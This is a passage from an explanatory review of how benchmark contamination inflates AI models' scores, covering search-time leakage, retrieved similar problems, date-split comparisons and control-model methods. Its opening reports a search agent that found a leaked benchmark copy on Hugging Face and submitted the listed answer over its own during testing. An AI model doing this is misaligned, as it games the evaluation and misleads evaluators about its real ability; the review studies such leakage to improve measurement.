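A model that can search the web can look for an older version of a question while it takes the test, even if it never trained on one. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) examined three search agents from the company Perplexity. They recorded every page the agents retrieved while answering three benchmarks and checked the addresses for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

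The agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions. The benchmark's makers had restricted access to it, but other users had posted open copies. In one case the agent worked out an answer, saw a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead. Because the affected questions might differ in difficulty from the rest, the team retested the agents on those same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the overall score is only about half a point, because few questions were affected.

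That estimate covers one website and one way of recognising a copy. To look for other sources, the team limited searches to pages dated before the benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those with no search. Some of the gain from searching therefore seems to have come from later pages, which could include copies and discussions of the questions. The division between earlier and later pages is approximate because many pages lack dates.

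Restricting a search by date, like filtering test questions by date, does not rule out older equivalent problems. An agent that took AIME 2025 with its searches limited to pages from before the exam could still find the Quora version of Problem 1, if that version is older than the exam.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of exposure: a search result that points to the benchmark, a page that contains the question or its source without the answer, and a page that contains both question and answer. The team tested an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was 19% at the step where it found an answer and 79% one step later. The team counted steps where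 the agent gave no answer as wrong, which lowers the first figure, but the jump is too large for this to explain all of it.

Finding the question without an answer did not help. The agent got 62% right on the 115 MedMCQA questions for which it found the question or its source but no answer, compared with 87% overall. These questions may have been harder, which kept the agent searching for longer. A near-duplicate of a mathematics problem might not help either if it comes without a solution, but Wang's team tested only medical questions.

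The paper reports that search contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. That figure seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% when no search result pointed to the benchmark. But the agent found the answer to only three of the 149, which can account for at most 2 points of the difference. The rest may reflect which questions led the agent to those search results.

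How often an agent finds answers also doesn't reliably indicate how much it gains from them. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. It could already answer 97% correctly without search, and it scored 99% with it.

### Showing a model similar solved problems

A model that searches may not find a related problem, but researchers can put one in the prompt, together with its solution. In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this with 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. GPT-4 first drafted a solution, and a keyword search then used the draft and the problem statement to find the two other problems most similar to the one being tested.

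GPT-4 solved 8.7% of the problems unaided and 14.3% with the two solved examples. When it could revise its program after a trial run on the sample inputs, it solved 12.4% without the examples and 20.2% with them. A chapter from a programming textbook helped less than the examples, raising the score to 10.3%. The weaker GPT-3.5 went from 0.6% to 5.5% with one example, so it could use solutions that it could rarely have produced itself.

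The retrieved problems were often not near-duplicates. For a problem about counting the places a cow could be standing in a field drawn as a string of parentheses, the search returned a problem about balanced parentheses. For another, it returned a problem that needs the same shortest-path algorithm, and GPT-4 reused much of the code's structure.

GPT-4 seems to have used the content of the examples, and not merely recalled the official solution to the problem in front of it after seeing them. Shi and colleagues tested this by deleting the critical parts of the retrieved solutions, and performance dropped significantly. GPT-4's programs also showed no significant overlap with the official ones.

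Later work has found smaller gains. Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, tested six older models on 81 Codeforces problems, each chosen because a search of about 13,000 other problems had found a similar one. The models solved 17.9% on average with no examples, 17.3% with random examples and 20.4% with similar ones. Similar examples led to 12 more correct solutions in 486 attempts than no examples did. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the six, went from solving 50 problems to 52.

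One likely reason for the difference is that Baggio's team searched by comparing only the problem statements with a general embedding model, which is a poor way to find shared algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on number theory with the examples but worse on data structures and combinatorics, where they may have misled it. Each category has so few problems that one or two solutions can change these results considerably.

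The effect also depends on the problem's difficulty. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes a search tool trained to find contest problems with the same underlying solution. Giving the model retrieved problems as examples helped on medium and hard problems, but on easy ones the model did worse with examples than without them under every selection method, including random choice.

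## Whether models do better on new problems that resemble old ones

Live benchmarks don't normally include a solved older problem in the prompt, although one can help a model. Their scores depend instead on how models handle new problems that resemble something in the training data. The most direct evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who compared 388 LiveCodeBench problems released after 1 September 2024 with their archive of older contest problems.

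### Similarity and pass rates on LiveCodeBench

For each new problem, the team used its duplicate retriever to compute the cosine similarity with every earlier problem in the archive, and kept the highest value. They then compared these values with the average pass rate of the models that LiveCodeBench had tested. The values ranged from roughly 0.45 to 0.90, and the pass rate rose with each higher band of similarity.

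The link between similarity and success varies across the three difficulty levels and is strongest for medium problems. Models solve few hard problems at any similarity, though success still rises slightly with similarity. For easy problems, success falls slightly as similarity rises, which Deng's team attributes to a few highly similar problems that models did badly on. These results do not fully support the claim in the paper's introduction that similar problems are easier for models regardless of difficulty.

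Similarity also varies with difficulty, although not by much:

| Difficulty | Mean of the highest similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.652 | 0.093 |
| Medium | 0.634 | 0.086 |
| Hard | 0.625 | 0.075 |

Deng and colleagues call the difference modest and conclude that similarity is a factor in its own right. But easy problems have both the highest mean similarity and the widest spread, which together can make them much more common among the most similar problems. Suppose similarity follows a bell curve at each difficulty level and the three levels are equally common. Easy problems would then make up 32% of problems with similarity between 0.40 and 0.50 but 59% of those between 0.80 and 0.90, while the share of hard problems would fall from 31% to 11%. If models solved 90% of easy problems, 60% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones regardless of similarity, the average pass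 rate would still rise from 57% in the lower band to 73% in the higher one.

So the overall trend could look much the same even if similarity had no effect. The trend among medium problems is better evidence because a changing mix of the three difficulty levels cannot produce it.

The same assumptions put only about 11 of the 388 problems in the top band and 19 in the bottom one. These small counts matter for the team's other finding, which compares models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini each have low, medium and high settings for how much computation they use on a problem. The high settings did much better than the low ones on the least similar problems, but the gap narrowed as similarity increased and nearly vanished in the top band. Deng's team suggests that weaker models can rely on memorised patterns when a problem is familiar.

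A gap between two models also narrows whenever the problems get easier, for any reason. Suppose the high setting always has four times the low setting's odds of success. On problems the low setting solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the high setting's are 4 to 1, and it succeeds 80% of the time. On problems the low setting solves 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so the high setting's are 36 to 1, and it succeeds 97% of the time. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 7, although the ratio between their odds stays the same. The finding does show that similar problems need less computation, but that would be true whether the problems were remembered or simply easy.

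### Why similar problems may be easier anyway

A problem that resembles many older ones probably uses a standard technique, which makes it easier for everyone, including human contestants who have practised that technique. If contestants also solve more of the high-similarity problems, the trend may have nothing to do with what was in a particular model's training data.

Splitting the problems into easy, medium and hard removes only part of this effect. Each label covers a wide range of difficulty, and the more familiar problems within a label may also be the easier ones. This could explain why medium problems show the strongest trend. Models solve nearly all the easy problems and hardly any of the hard ones, so pass rates can vary much only on the medium ones.

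The retriever might give simple tasks higher similarity scores. A short statement that asks for the number of pairs with a given sum has few details to distinguish it from hundreds of others, while a long story with unusual rules has many. Deng's team trained the retriever partly on simplified problem statements, which may add to this tendency. A new AtCoder problem may also score as similar partly because of the site's house style, since the team collected many archive problems from AtCoder, one of LiveCodeBench's three sources. If models also solve AtCoder problems more often than the others, similarity and success will be correlated for a reason unrelated to repetition.

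Some of the most similar pairs may not be duplicates, but the top band has so few problems that an experienced contestant could check them in an afternoon.

### Evidence that would separate familiarity from ease

Human solve rates on the same problems would help most. Contest sites record who solved what, and researchers already use these records to measure difficulty. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), for example, sorts 83 problems from university contests into thirds by the share of contestants who solved them. Researchers could use solve rates to pair problems in Deng's data that equally many people solved, one with a close predecessor and one without. If models still did better on the problems with close predecessors, ease would be a much less likely explanation.

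Even this comparison has a flaw, because some contestants will have seen the older problem too. Matching on human solve rates therefore removes any advantage that people and models share, and leaves only the extra advantage that models get. A result of zero would not prove that models gain nothing from familiar problems. People and models also don't always find the same problems hard. At the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, a Google model solved a problem that no team solved (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*).

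Training cutoffs allow a neater test. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2023 as the cutoff for o3-mini and May 2024 for o4-mini. Deng's archive runs to December 2024, so it contains more than a year of problems that o3-mini cannot have trained on. Because the archive records when each problem appeared, one could measure each test problem's similarity to archive problems from before the cutoff and, separately, to those from after it. If exposure explains the trend, only similarity to the earlier problems should predict o3-mini's success. If both similarities predict it equally well, test problems that resemble archive problems are probably just easier.

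Deng and colleagues tested models on LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 or later, with and without similar older problems in the prompt. The older problems dated from before April 2023, and each came with an accepted solution. When the team's own retriever selected them, qwen-coder-turbo's score rose from 35.75% to 40.75%, qwen-coder-plus's from 51.25% to 55%, and the stronger qwen3-coder-plus's from 76.75% to 78%. Differences in difficulty cannot explain these gains, because the models attempted the same test problems both times.

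The strongest model may have gained less because it could already solve most of the problems without help, or because it had already learned from the older problems. The experiment measures what a model gains from seeing the older problems again, which could be much less than it gained from them during training.

### When an old solution no longer works

Resemblance can also mislead a model. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) alters known contest problems so that the original solution fails. In one example, the original problem can be solved with prefix sums, where a program stores the running totals of a list and gets the sum of any stretch with a single subtraction. The altered problem lets the numbers change between queries, so the program would have to keep recalculating the totals, which takes too long. The new problem needs a segment tree, which stores the sums of nested blocks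 and can update them quickly.

Five older models solved 85.1% of the original problems on average and 53.6% of the altered ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, tested on 52 problems each, dropped by about 33 points. Some of the drop must come from the altered problems being harder, but it is difficult to say how much without human solve rates. So Song and colleagues also counted how many of the wrong programs reused the old algorithm, which is a more specific sign that a model treated the altered problem as the one it knew. GPT-4o's wrong programs did this more often when the prompt included the original problem.

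Reasoning first reduced the weakness in at least one model. GPT-4o-mini solved 44.3% of the altered problems when it wrote a program straight away and 81.8% when the prompt told it to reason first. The tests were also not always strict enough. For one altered problem, every sampled program passed despite using a greedy method that is wrong in general. This makes the pass rates less certain, but it also illustrates how a familiar method can look right until a test exposes the difference.

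### Known techniques and fresh observations

LiveCodeBench Pro comes closer to separating familiarity from difficulty because it adjusts for how hard human contestants found each problem. Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems, mostly from Codeforces and from university and school olympiads, during the contests, before solutions appeared online. Olympiad medalists then sorted the problems by the kind of thinking each requires.

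- Knowledge-heavy problems become much easier for someone who knows the right technique. In one, the solver must find the fewest digits to change so that one string of 0s and 1s appears inside another, with up to a million digits in each. The fast Fourier transform can count the mismatches at every position at once.
- Logic-heavy problems need a long derivation in which each step is fairly natural, such as working out how to count the ways to split people into groups under a limit on how uneven the groups are.
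- Observation-heavy problems depend on an insight that makes the rest short. In the paper's example, two players take turns painting over pairs of neighbouring red and blue cells. The winner depends on which colour has more cells and, if they are equal, on a pattern that repeats every 34 cells.

The last example shows how hard these types are to distinguish. The formula for the repeating pattern is the same as in Dawson's Kayles, a game that mathematicians analysed decades ago, and the pattern's period of 34 is well known to specialists. A model that has read about Dawson's Kayles may recognise the pattern, which a contestant has to discover by tabulating small cases. The paper also lists binary search as observation-heavy in its table but discusses it with the logic-heavy topics.

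To compare topics fairly, the team converted results into ratings. On Codeforces a problem of rating d is one that a contestant of rating d has a 50% chance of solving. For a solver of rating r, the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

On its high setting, o4-mini solved 75% of problems on two pointers (a technique for scanning a list from two positions) and only 37% of those on segment trees. But the segment tree problems were harder, with an average difficulty of 2629 compared with 1777 for two pointers. Using each problem's own difficulty, the team rated the model 1923 on two pointers and 2495 on segment trees, so it was much stronger on segment trees despite the lower pass rate. Putting each group's average difficulty into the formula gives similar ratings of about 1970 and 2540.

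The formula also shows how coarse a difficulty label can be. LiveCodeBench Pro's medium level covers ratings from 2000 to 3000. For a solver rated 2116, as o4-mini-high was overall, the chance of success falls from 66% at the bottom of that range to less than 1% at the top. LiveCodeBench sets its labels differently, but if its ranges are nearly this wide, an effect of easier problems could easily be mistaken for an effect of similarity in Deng's analysis.

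| Kind of problem | o4-mini-high | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Segment trees | 2495 | Strong for most |
| Combinatorics, dynamic programming | Above grandmaster level (about 2400) | Good for most |
| Two pointers | 1923 | – |
| Game theory, greedy, ad hoc, constructive | – | Mostly below 1500 |
| Careful case analysis | Above 1500, but among its weaker areas | All below 1500 |
| Interactive problems | About 1500 | Also weak |

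Human contestants were more consistent across topics. Zheng's team attributes the models' strength on knowledge-heavy problems to the required patterns appearing word for word in the training data. This is plausible for something like a segment tree, whose code appears in many tutorials, but the team did not search any training data to check.

The contest format could produce part of the same pattern. Segment tree problems take a lot of careful typing under time pressure, which makes them harder for people and raises their official ratings. Models write long code easily. Across 125 failed submissions each, o3-mini made 25 fewer implementation errors than people of similar rating and 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm. Some of its high rating on such problems may therefore be due to the trouble people have with the coding. The low score for two pointers, which the team also counts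 as knowledge-heavy, suggests that knowing a standard technique is not enough.

Codeforces runs educational rounds, which teach textbook methods, and Division 2 rounds, which more often require a creative trick. Ten models averaged a rating of about 1333 in educational rounds and 1146 in Division 2 rounds. These ratings already account for difficulty, so harder problems alone should not explain the gap. This supports the view that models do better on familiar methods, but it gives little evidence about near-duplicates, since a textbook method can appear in a problem that nobody has posed before.

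Organisers may now be widening this gap on purpose. Ratings for o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900 over successive contests, and Zheng's team suggests that problem-setters had begun to choose tasks that are hard for models, to discourage cheating. If so, new contests contain fewer standard problems than old ones, and the effect of resemblance will change from year to year.

### Scores since 2025

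In 2025, none of the models that Zheng's team tested solved any hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, and o4-mini-high led on medium ones with 53.5%. Later that year, *FAIR* (2025) reported that GPT-5 on its high setting scored 5.9% on the hard problems. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an overall rating of 2887 on Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard, compared with 2116 for the best model in the original paper. In September 2026, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues reported in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 solved 83.8% of the benchmark's problems on a single attempt.

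A model rated 2887 overall can hardly still be rated 1500 on greedy, constructive and case-analysis problems, because these make up a large part of the benchmark. The gap between problem types has lasted longer in smaller models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that performed at a rating above 2600 in one Codeforces round and solved nothing in another, even with eight attempts at each problem. It did well with standard techniques but often struggled with ad hoc ideas. Its successor still had trouble with constructive and interactive problems, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

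The original LiveCodeBench is now of little use for measuring the effect of similarity. Its latest release ends with contests from April 2025, according to *ODSA* (2026), so none of its problems pass a date filter for a model with a later cutoff. Scores are also high. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026) with 90.52% in September. On another set of LeetCode problems, *PerfArena* (2026) lists acceptance rates for GPT-6 Astra of 100% on easy and medium problems and 99% on hard ones. When a model solves almost everything, its scores cannot show whether similar problems are easier for it, so repeating Deng's analysis today would require harder problems.

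Some sets are harder, but their makers choose problems partly because models fail on them. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes 91 problems (64 reworked LiveCodeBench problems and 27 difficult originals) on which GPT-5.5 scored 62.6%. Because the selection favoured difficult problems, this score does not show that the models had been relying on the familiar versions.

The 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school students, was a stricter test of novelty. Ficek and colleagues ran their system before the problems became public, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system cannot have trained on those problems, but its developers had used a collection of 22,000 older ones from two decades of contests and online platforms. They removed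 duplicates of problems in their earlier test sets from this collection, but could not have done the same for an unpublished contest. The result shows great skill on new problems, but not how closely those problems resembled old ones.

### What solved open problems imply

Some problems had no existing solution for a model to learn. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and mathematicians came to believe that no arrangement does much better. They expected the maximum to stay below n^(1 + ε) for every ε > 0 once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

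A near-duplicate cannot explain this success, because a solution to an equivalent problem would already have settled the conjecture. Most of what the model could have read about the conjecture also supported the wrong answer. These systems can therefore succeed without repeating old solutions, whatever part repetition plays in their benchmark scores.

The proof draws heavily on older mathematics. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematicians' companion paper, describes how the proof builds the points from systems of numbers called number fields. The construction needs ever larger fields whose root discriminant, a measure of size, stays bounded. Mathematicians had already used sequences of such fields for other purposes, including sequences with the special property that the proof requires. Scientific American also describes the tools as familiar, although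 their use on this problem appears to be new. So the achievement was seeing that known methods applied where nobody had successfully used them, which is much more than recognising a standard exercise.

None of this makes a particular benchmark score more trustworthy. A benchmark score is supposed to measure how often a model solves problems of a certain kind, and a single proof shows only that a system can solve some unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's system was an internal model, so its success is weak evidence about a different model on a leaderboard. Even a model that could work out an answer may remember it instead, as a mathematician who could prove Pythagoras's theorem will usually just quote it.

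Repeated problems can still cause a test to rank two capable models in the wrong order. Suppose that 30 of a test's 100 questions closely resemble older problems. Model A solves 95% of these and 60% of the others, for a total of 70.5%. Model B solves 70% of both kinds, for a total of 70%. Model A scores slightly higher overall, although Model B scores 10 points higher on the questions that don't closely resemble older problems.

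## What scores before and after the cutoff can reveal

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can only use its answers and the questions' dates to estimate how much repeated problems add to its score. The usual method is a date-split comparison, which checks whether the model does worse on questions from after its training cutoff than on questions of the same kind from before it. Many researchers read a drop as a sign of contamination, and some read the absence of a drop as a sign that the scores are clean.

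### What the gap leaves out

Suppose that a share u of the older questions have an equivalent in the training data, counting the question itself, and that a share v of the newer ones do. Suppose also that an equivalent adds d to the chance of success, and that the model would score p without any. Then:

older score = p + ud

newer score = p + vd

gap = (u − v)d

The newer score is too high by vd, but the older score also includes that amount, so it cancels out of the gap. If p is 50%, u is 0.9, v is 0.6 and d is 20 points, the model scores 68% on the older questions and 62% on the newer ones. The gap is 6 points, but the newer score is 12 points too high. A reader who sees only these two scores might use 62% as the score corrected for contamination, although the true score is 50%.

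The same 6-point gap would appear if u were 0.3 and v were zero, and then the newer score would be accurate. If u and v were equal, there would be no gap, however inflated both scores were. So the gap measures only the extra help that older questions get, which a date filter already removes.

If the newer questions are also harder by h points, the gap becomes (u − v)d + h, and the two scores alone are not enough to work out how much of it comes from difficulty.

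### Comparisons on contests and puzzles

In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), Roberts, Thakur and colleagues checked whether difficulty explains the drop. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training cutoffs were in September 2021, on problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles meant to be solved with a program. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public code on the code-sharing site GitHub. They then tested whether this count predicted success, after allowing for the problem's difficulty rating.

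Roberts and colleagues found that, for problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds of GPT-4 succeeding on Codeforces and 47.8% higher odds on Project Euler. They found no significant link for problems from after the cutoff. This is better evidence of contamination than a drop in scores alone, because if popular problems were simply easier, popularity should predict success on both sides of the date. However, newer problems had had less time to spread, which makes a link harder to detect. The study also found no significant change in the mix of topics or difficulty ratings after the cutoff.

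The Project Euler result is especially clear. The models solved some of the older puzzles and none of the 73 newer ones. They had to give the final number without running any code, which is nearly impossible for many of these puzzles unless the model has memorized the answer.

These results concern only copies of the problems themselves. A GitHub search for a problem's name does not find an older problem with the same solution, so the study provides no evidence about v.

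Balunovic and colleagues used human results to correct for difficulty when they compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They treated two scores as equivalent if they gave a contestant the same rank among the human entrants. For example, if a contestant needed 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025 to outscore nine in ten entrants, a model with 50% in 2025 should have about 60% in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points more on the 2024 exam than this method predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points more. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

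This is a strong sign that many models had trained on the 2024 AIME. The 2025 scores may also be inflated, because the same group found older versions of 8 of that year's 30 problems, but comparing the two years doesn't show by how much. If the whole 2024 paper was in the training data (u = 1) and v is 8/30, a 15-point excess means that d is about 20 points and the 2025 score is about 5 points too high. That is probably an overestimate for those eight problems, because a loosely similar question should help less than an exact copy, and most of the eight were easy anyway. But if the search missed many older versions and v is really 0.5, the same excess means that d is 30 points and the 2025 score is 15 points too high.

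Current models show similar drops. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on riddles, ciphers and logic puzzles from a question-and-answer site. All nine scored lower on puzzles posted from May 2026 onwards than on those from 2020 or earlier, by 6 to 24 points. The newest group has only 56 puzzles, and only the three largest drops are more than twice their standard error. Two of those three belong to Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose cutoffs extend into June 2026, so they may have trained on some of the new puzzles. Lack of exposure is therefore a poor explanation for their drops, and the new puzzles may be harder. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations and that they did not control for new posts that repeat older puzzles.

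### Questions that show no drop

Whether scores drop after the cutoff depends on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. They had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from these papers into questions that take at least five steps to solve and have one definite answer. After checks by a second model and by people, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained.

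The team tested eight models, two each from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. If training on a paper helped a model answer questions about it, scores should have fallen after each model's cutoff. They rose instead, by 2.19 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78.

The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same kind of source by removing five meaningful terms from a paper's abstract. They also ran two tests in which o4-mini reworded existing questions but kept their solutions. The table lists the changes reported with numbers. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, it gives accuracy as judged by a model.

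| Questions | Models | Change after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions from papers | Eight models | +2.2 on average |
| Blanks in abstracts of 400 of these papers | o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | −0.7, −2.3, −1.5 |
| Blanks in abstracts from an earlier collection | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.8, −5.3, −3.5 |
| News questions from Wikipedia, original wording | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini | −2.7, −1.0, −7.6 |
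| The same news questions, reworded | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini | −0.6, +2.8, −5.0 |

Zhang and colleagues scored the blanks in three ways, and the score fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and scoring method. This is weaker evidence than 18 separate tests would give, because the three methods mark the same answers from only six models. The drops for the 400 papers are also small. Five blanks per paper make 2,000 in all, which implies a standard error of more than 2 points for the difference between earlier and later papers. The larger drops come from the earlier collection and older models.

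The other rewording test is the most relevant to programming contests. LiveCodeBench was a well-known example of a drop in scores after the cutoff, so the team had o4-mini reword 400 of its problems so that the original programs still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both shown the drop on the original wording, but neither showed a clear drop on the reworded problems.

A natural explanation is that the models recognised the text of the older problems and lost that advantage when the text changed. This fits the news questions too, although for two of the three models the drop there shrank without disappearing. But a flat result doesn't show that exposure stopped helping once the wording changed. In the formula, it means that (u − v)d is close to zero, either because d is small or because u and v are nearly equal. If models gain about as much from older equivalents of the newer problems as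 they gain from having seen the older ones in different words, the result will be flat and both scores will be too high. Finetuning experiments have shown that reworded copies can raise scores considerably, so we can't safely assume that d is small.

Changes in difficulty could also have hidden a drop in scores on the questions from papers. A training cutoff shouldn't make a model better at questions from later papers, so the 2-point rise suggests that those questions were easier. The team says one possible reason is that the growing number of papers posted online includes more trivial ones. If the later questions were 5 points easier, for example, that would have hidden an advantage of nearly 3 points on the earlier ones.

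### Tracing an answer back to a paper

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a link between questions and training documents inside a model. They used influence functions, which estimate how a little more training on a document would change the model's answer to a question. For a document z, the estimate is

influence(z) ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer, and L(z) is the model's loss on the document. The symbol ∇ is the rate of change as each of the model's internal numbers varies. The matrix G describes how sharply the loss curves, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The influence is large and positive if adjustments that improve the model's predictions of the document would also make the answer more likely.

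The calculation requires the training data, so the team used OLMo 2 7B, an open model, and 40 papers known to be in its data. They wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one multi-step question for each paper, mixed the papers with other training documents to make a set of 10,000, and ranked the documents by influence. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For the multi-step questions, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and was in the top three 25% of the time.

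The team takes this to mean that models recall the source for one type of question and mostly not for the other. That is plausible, but an abstract with five gaps has almost the same words as its source, and this overlap alone could produce a high ranking. The lower figure is also far above chance. The source came first for 7 questions out of 40, while a given paper would come first by chance once in 10,000 tries. Even when the source paper ranks low, other documents may have helped. Ruis and colleagues found that models draw on many texts that demonstrate a procedure, so a textbook that covers the same method could matter more than the paper itself. The experiment used one small model and 40 papers, which is too few to establish how often this happens.

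Zhang and colleagues do not claim that similar scores before and after the cutoff show that a benchmark is uncontaminated. Their experiment used papers that were certainly in the training data, but the multi-step questions about them only occasionally led back to the source.

### Adding a control model

Economists face a similar problem when they want to know whether a new law changed something that was already changing. They often look at a place that did not pass the law and subtract the change there. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, apply this method, called difference-in-differences, to language models:

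estimate = (target before − target after) − (control before − control after)

If the tested model falls from 70% to 60% at its cutoff while a control model falls from 65% to 59% on the same questions, the estimated effect of exposure is 10 − 6 = 4 points. This estimate is valid only if the control's exposure doesn't change at that date, so that its drop reflects only the questions.

Without an outside reference, a model's score on the older problems cannot show how much exposure inflated it. If a model solves 80% of them, exposure could account for anywhere from none to all of that score, and testing the model on more problems of the same kind does not narrow the range.

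Most of their work concerns forecasting, where models estimate the probability of events using questions from a benchmark called ForecastBench. They scored five leading models only on events decided at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the training data could not have included the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of these events. A model has more information about the months near its cutoff, so it is better at predicting what happens soon afterwards. This makes results like those in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), where forecasting accuracy was 5 to 26 points higher for events before the cutoff, hard to interpret. Code can go out of date in the same way. In *LibEvoBench* (2026), scores on tasks with changing software libraries fell by 4.8 points across releases that all preceded the cutoff, and by another 8.3 points after it. Contest mathematics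 goes out of date much less, so a change in difficulty is the bigger concern there.

#### Jumps on LiveCodeBench

For LiveCodeBench, Zhang and Stadie compared problems from the 160 days before and after each tested model's cutoff. They used models with 2025 cutoffs as controls, since these could have trained on problems from both before and after the tested models' earlier cutoffs. The estimated jump at the cutoff was 9.0 points for GPT-4o (October 2023) and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024). Neither model had a significant jump at any of the other five dates tested. When they compared problems of equal difficulty, GPT-4o's result held up, but Claude's became marginal.

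These are probably the best estimates so far of how much GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained from having older contest problems in their training data. But the method assumes that leakage stops at the cutoff. That is reasonable for forecasts, because nobody can report an event's outcome before it happens, whereas a new contest problem may have an equivalent that is years old. A good control removes the change in difficulty, h, leaving (u − v)d. The 9 points are therefore in addition to whatever the models gain from older equivalents on both sides of the date.

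#### A control that did not match

Good controls are also hard to find. The control must be a model that would have followed the same trend as the newer model if there were no leakage, and Zhang and Stadie tested this where they could. Their main forecasting comparison used Qwen3.5 as the target and GPT-5 as the control. They chose GPT-5 in advance because its results over time were closer to Qwen3.5's than another candidate's were. The estimated reduction in squared forecasting error was 0.020, which was not significantly different from zero.

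They then looked at events from late February 2026 onwards, which neither model could have seen in training. If GPT-5 were a good control, the difference between the two models should have stayed about the same. Instead, Qwen3.5's performance relative to GPT-5 fell by about 0.015 a month. The average dates of the earlier and later events in the main comparison are 9.5 months apart, so a steady trend of that size would raise the estimate by about 0.14, seven times its actual value of 0.020. Zhang and Stadie rely only on the trend's direction. If the trend also held around the date they tested, it would make leakage look larger than it was, so it could not have hidden a real effect. But because the test failed, 0.020 is not a usable measurement of leakage.

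The estimate depends heavily on the choice of control. Replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised it from 0.020 to 0.055. Older benchmarks may have no suitable control. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for nine of the benchmarks, none of the models had a cutoff before the benchmark's release.

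Even with a perfect control, the gap at the cutoff may differ from the inflation. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same text, but for one copy they added the outcomes of events it would later have to forecast. The gap at the artificial cutoff was 0.052, while the average inflation was 0.024. The difference arose partly because 83% of the reported outcomes were "no". Training on them biased the model towards "no", which lowered its scores on later events and widened the gap.

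### Signs in the answers themselves

A model's answers can provide more evidence of memory than its score does. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested models on repairing crashes in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. More of the models' repairs were nearly identical to the developers' own when the bug predated the cutoff. There are usually many ways to fix a bug, so a close match suggests memory in a way that correctness alone does not.

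Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. According to the review in *Excess Separability* (2026), one of the most rigorous compares the published order of a benchmark's questions with random orders. A model that assigns a higher probability to the published order must have seen the file, but the test cannot detect paraphrased copies or questions that entered the training data one at a time. Tests that look for unusually high confidence in a question's exact wording are also of limited use for detecting near-duplicates.

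In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for altered copies. For each question, they had the model write 50 answers with some randomness. They took the 20 tokens in each answer to which the model had assigned the lowest probabilities, added up the logarithms of those probabilities and divided the sum by the answer's length. The result, D, is low if the answer contains many improbable tokens for its length. The test statistic is the variance of D across the 50 answers.

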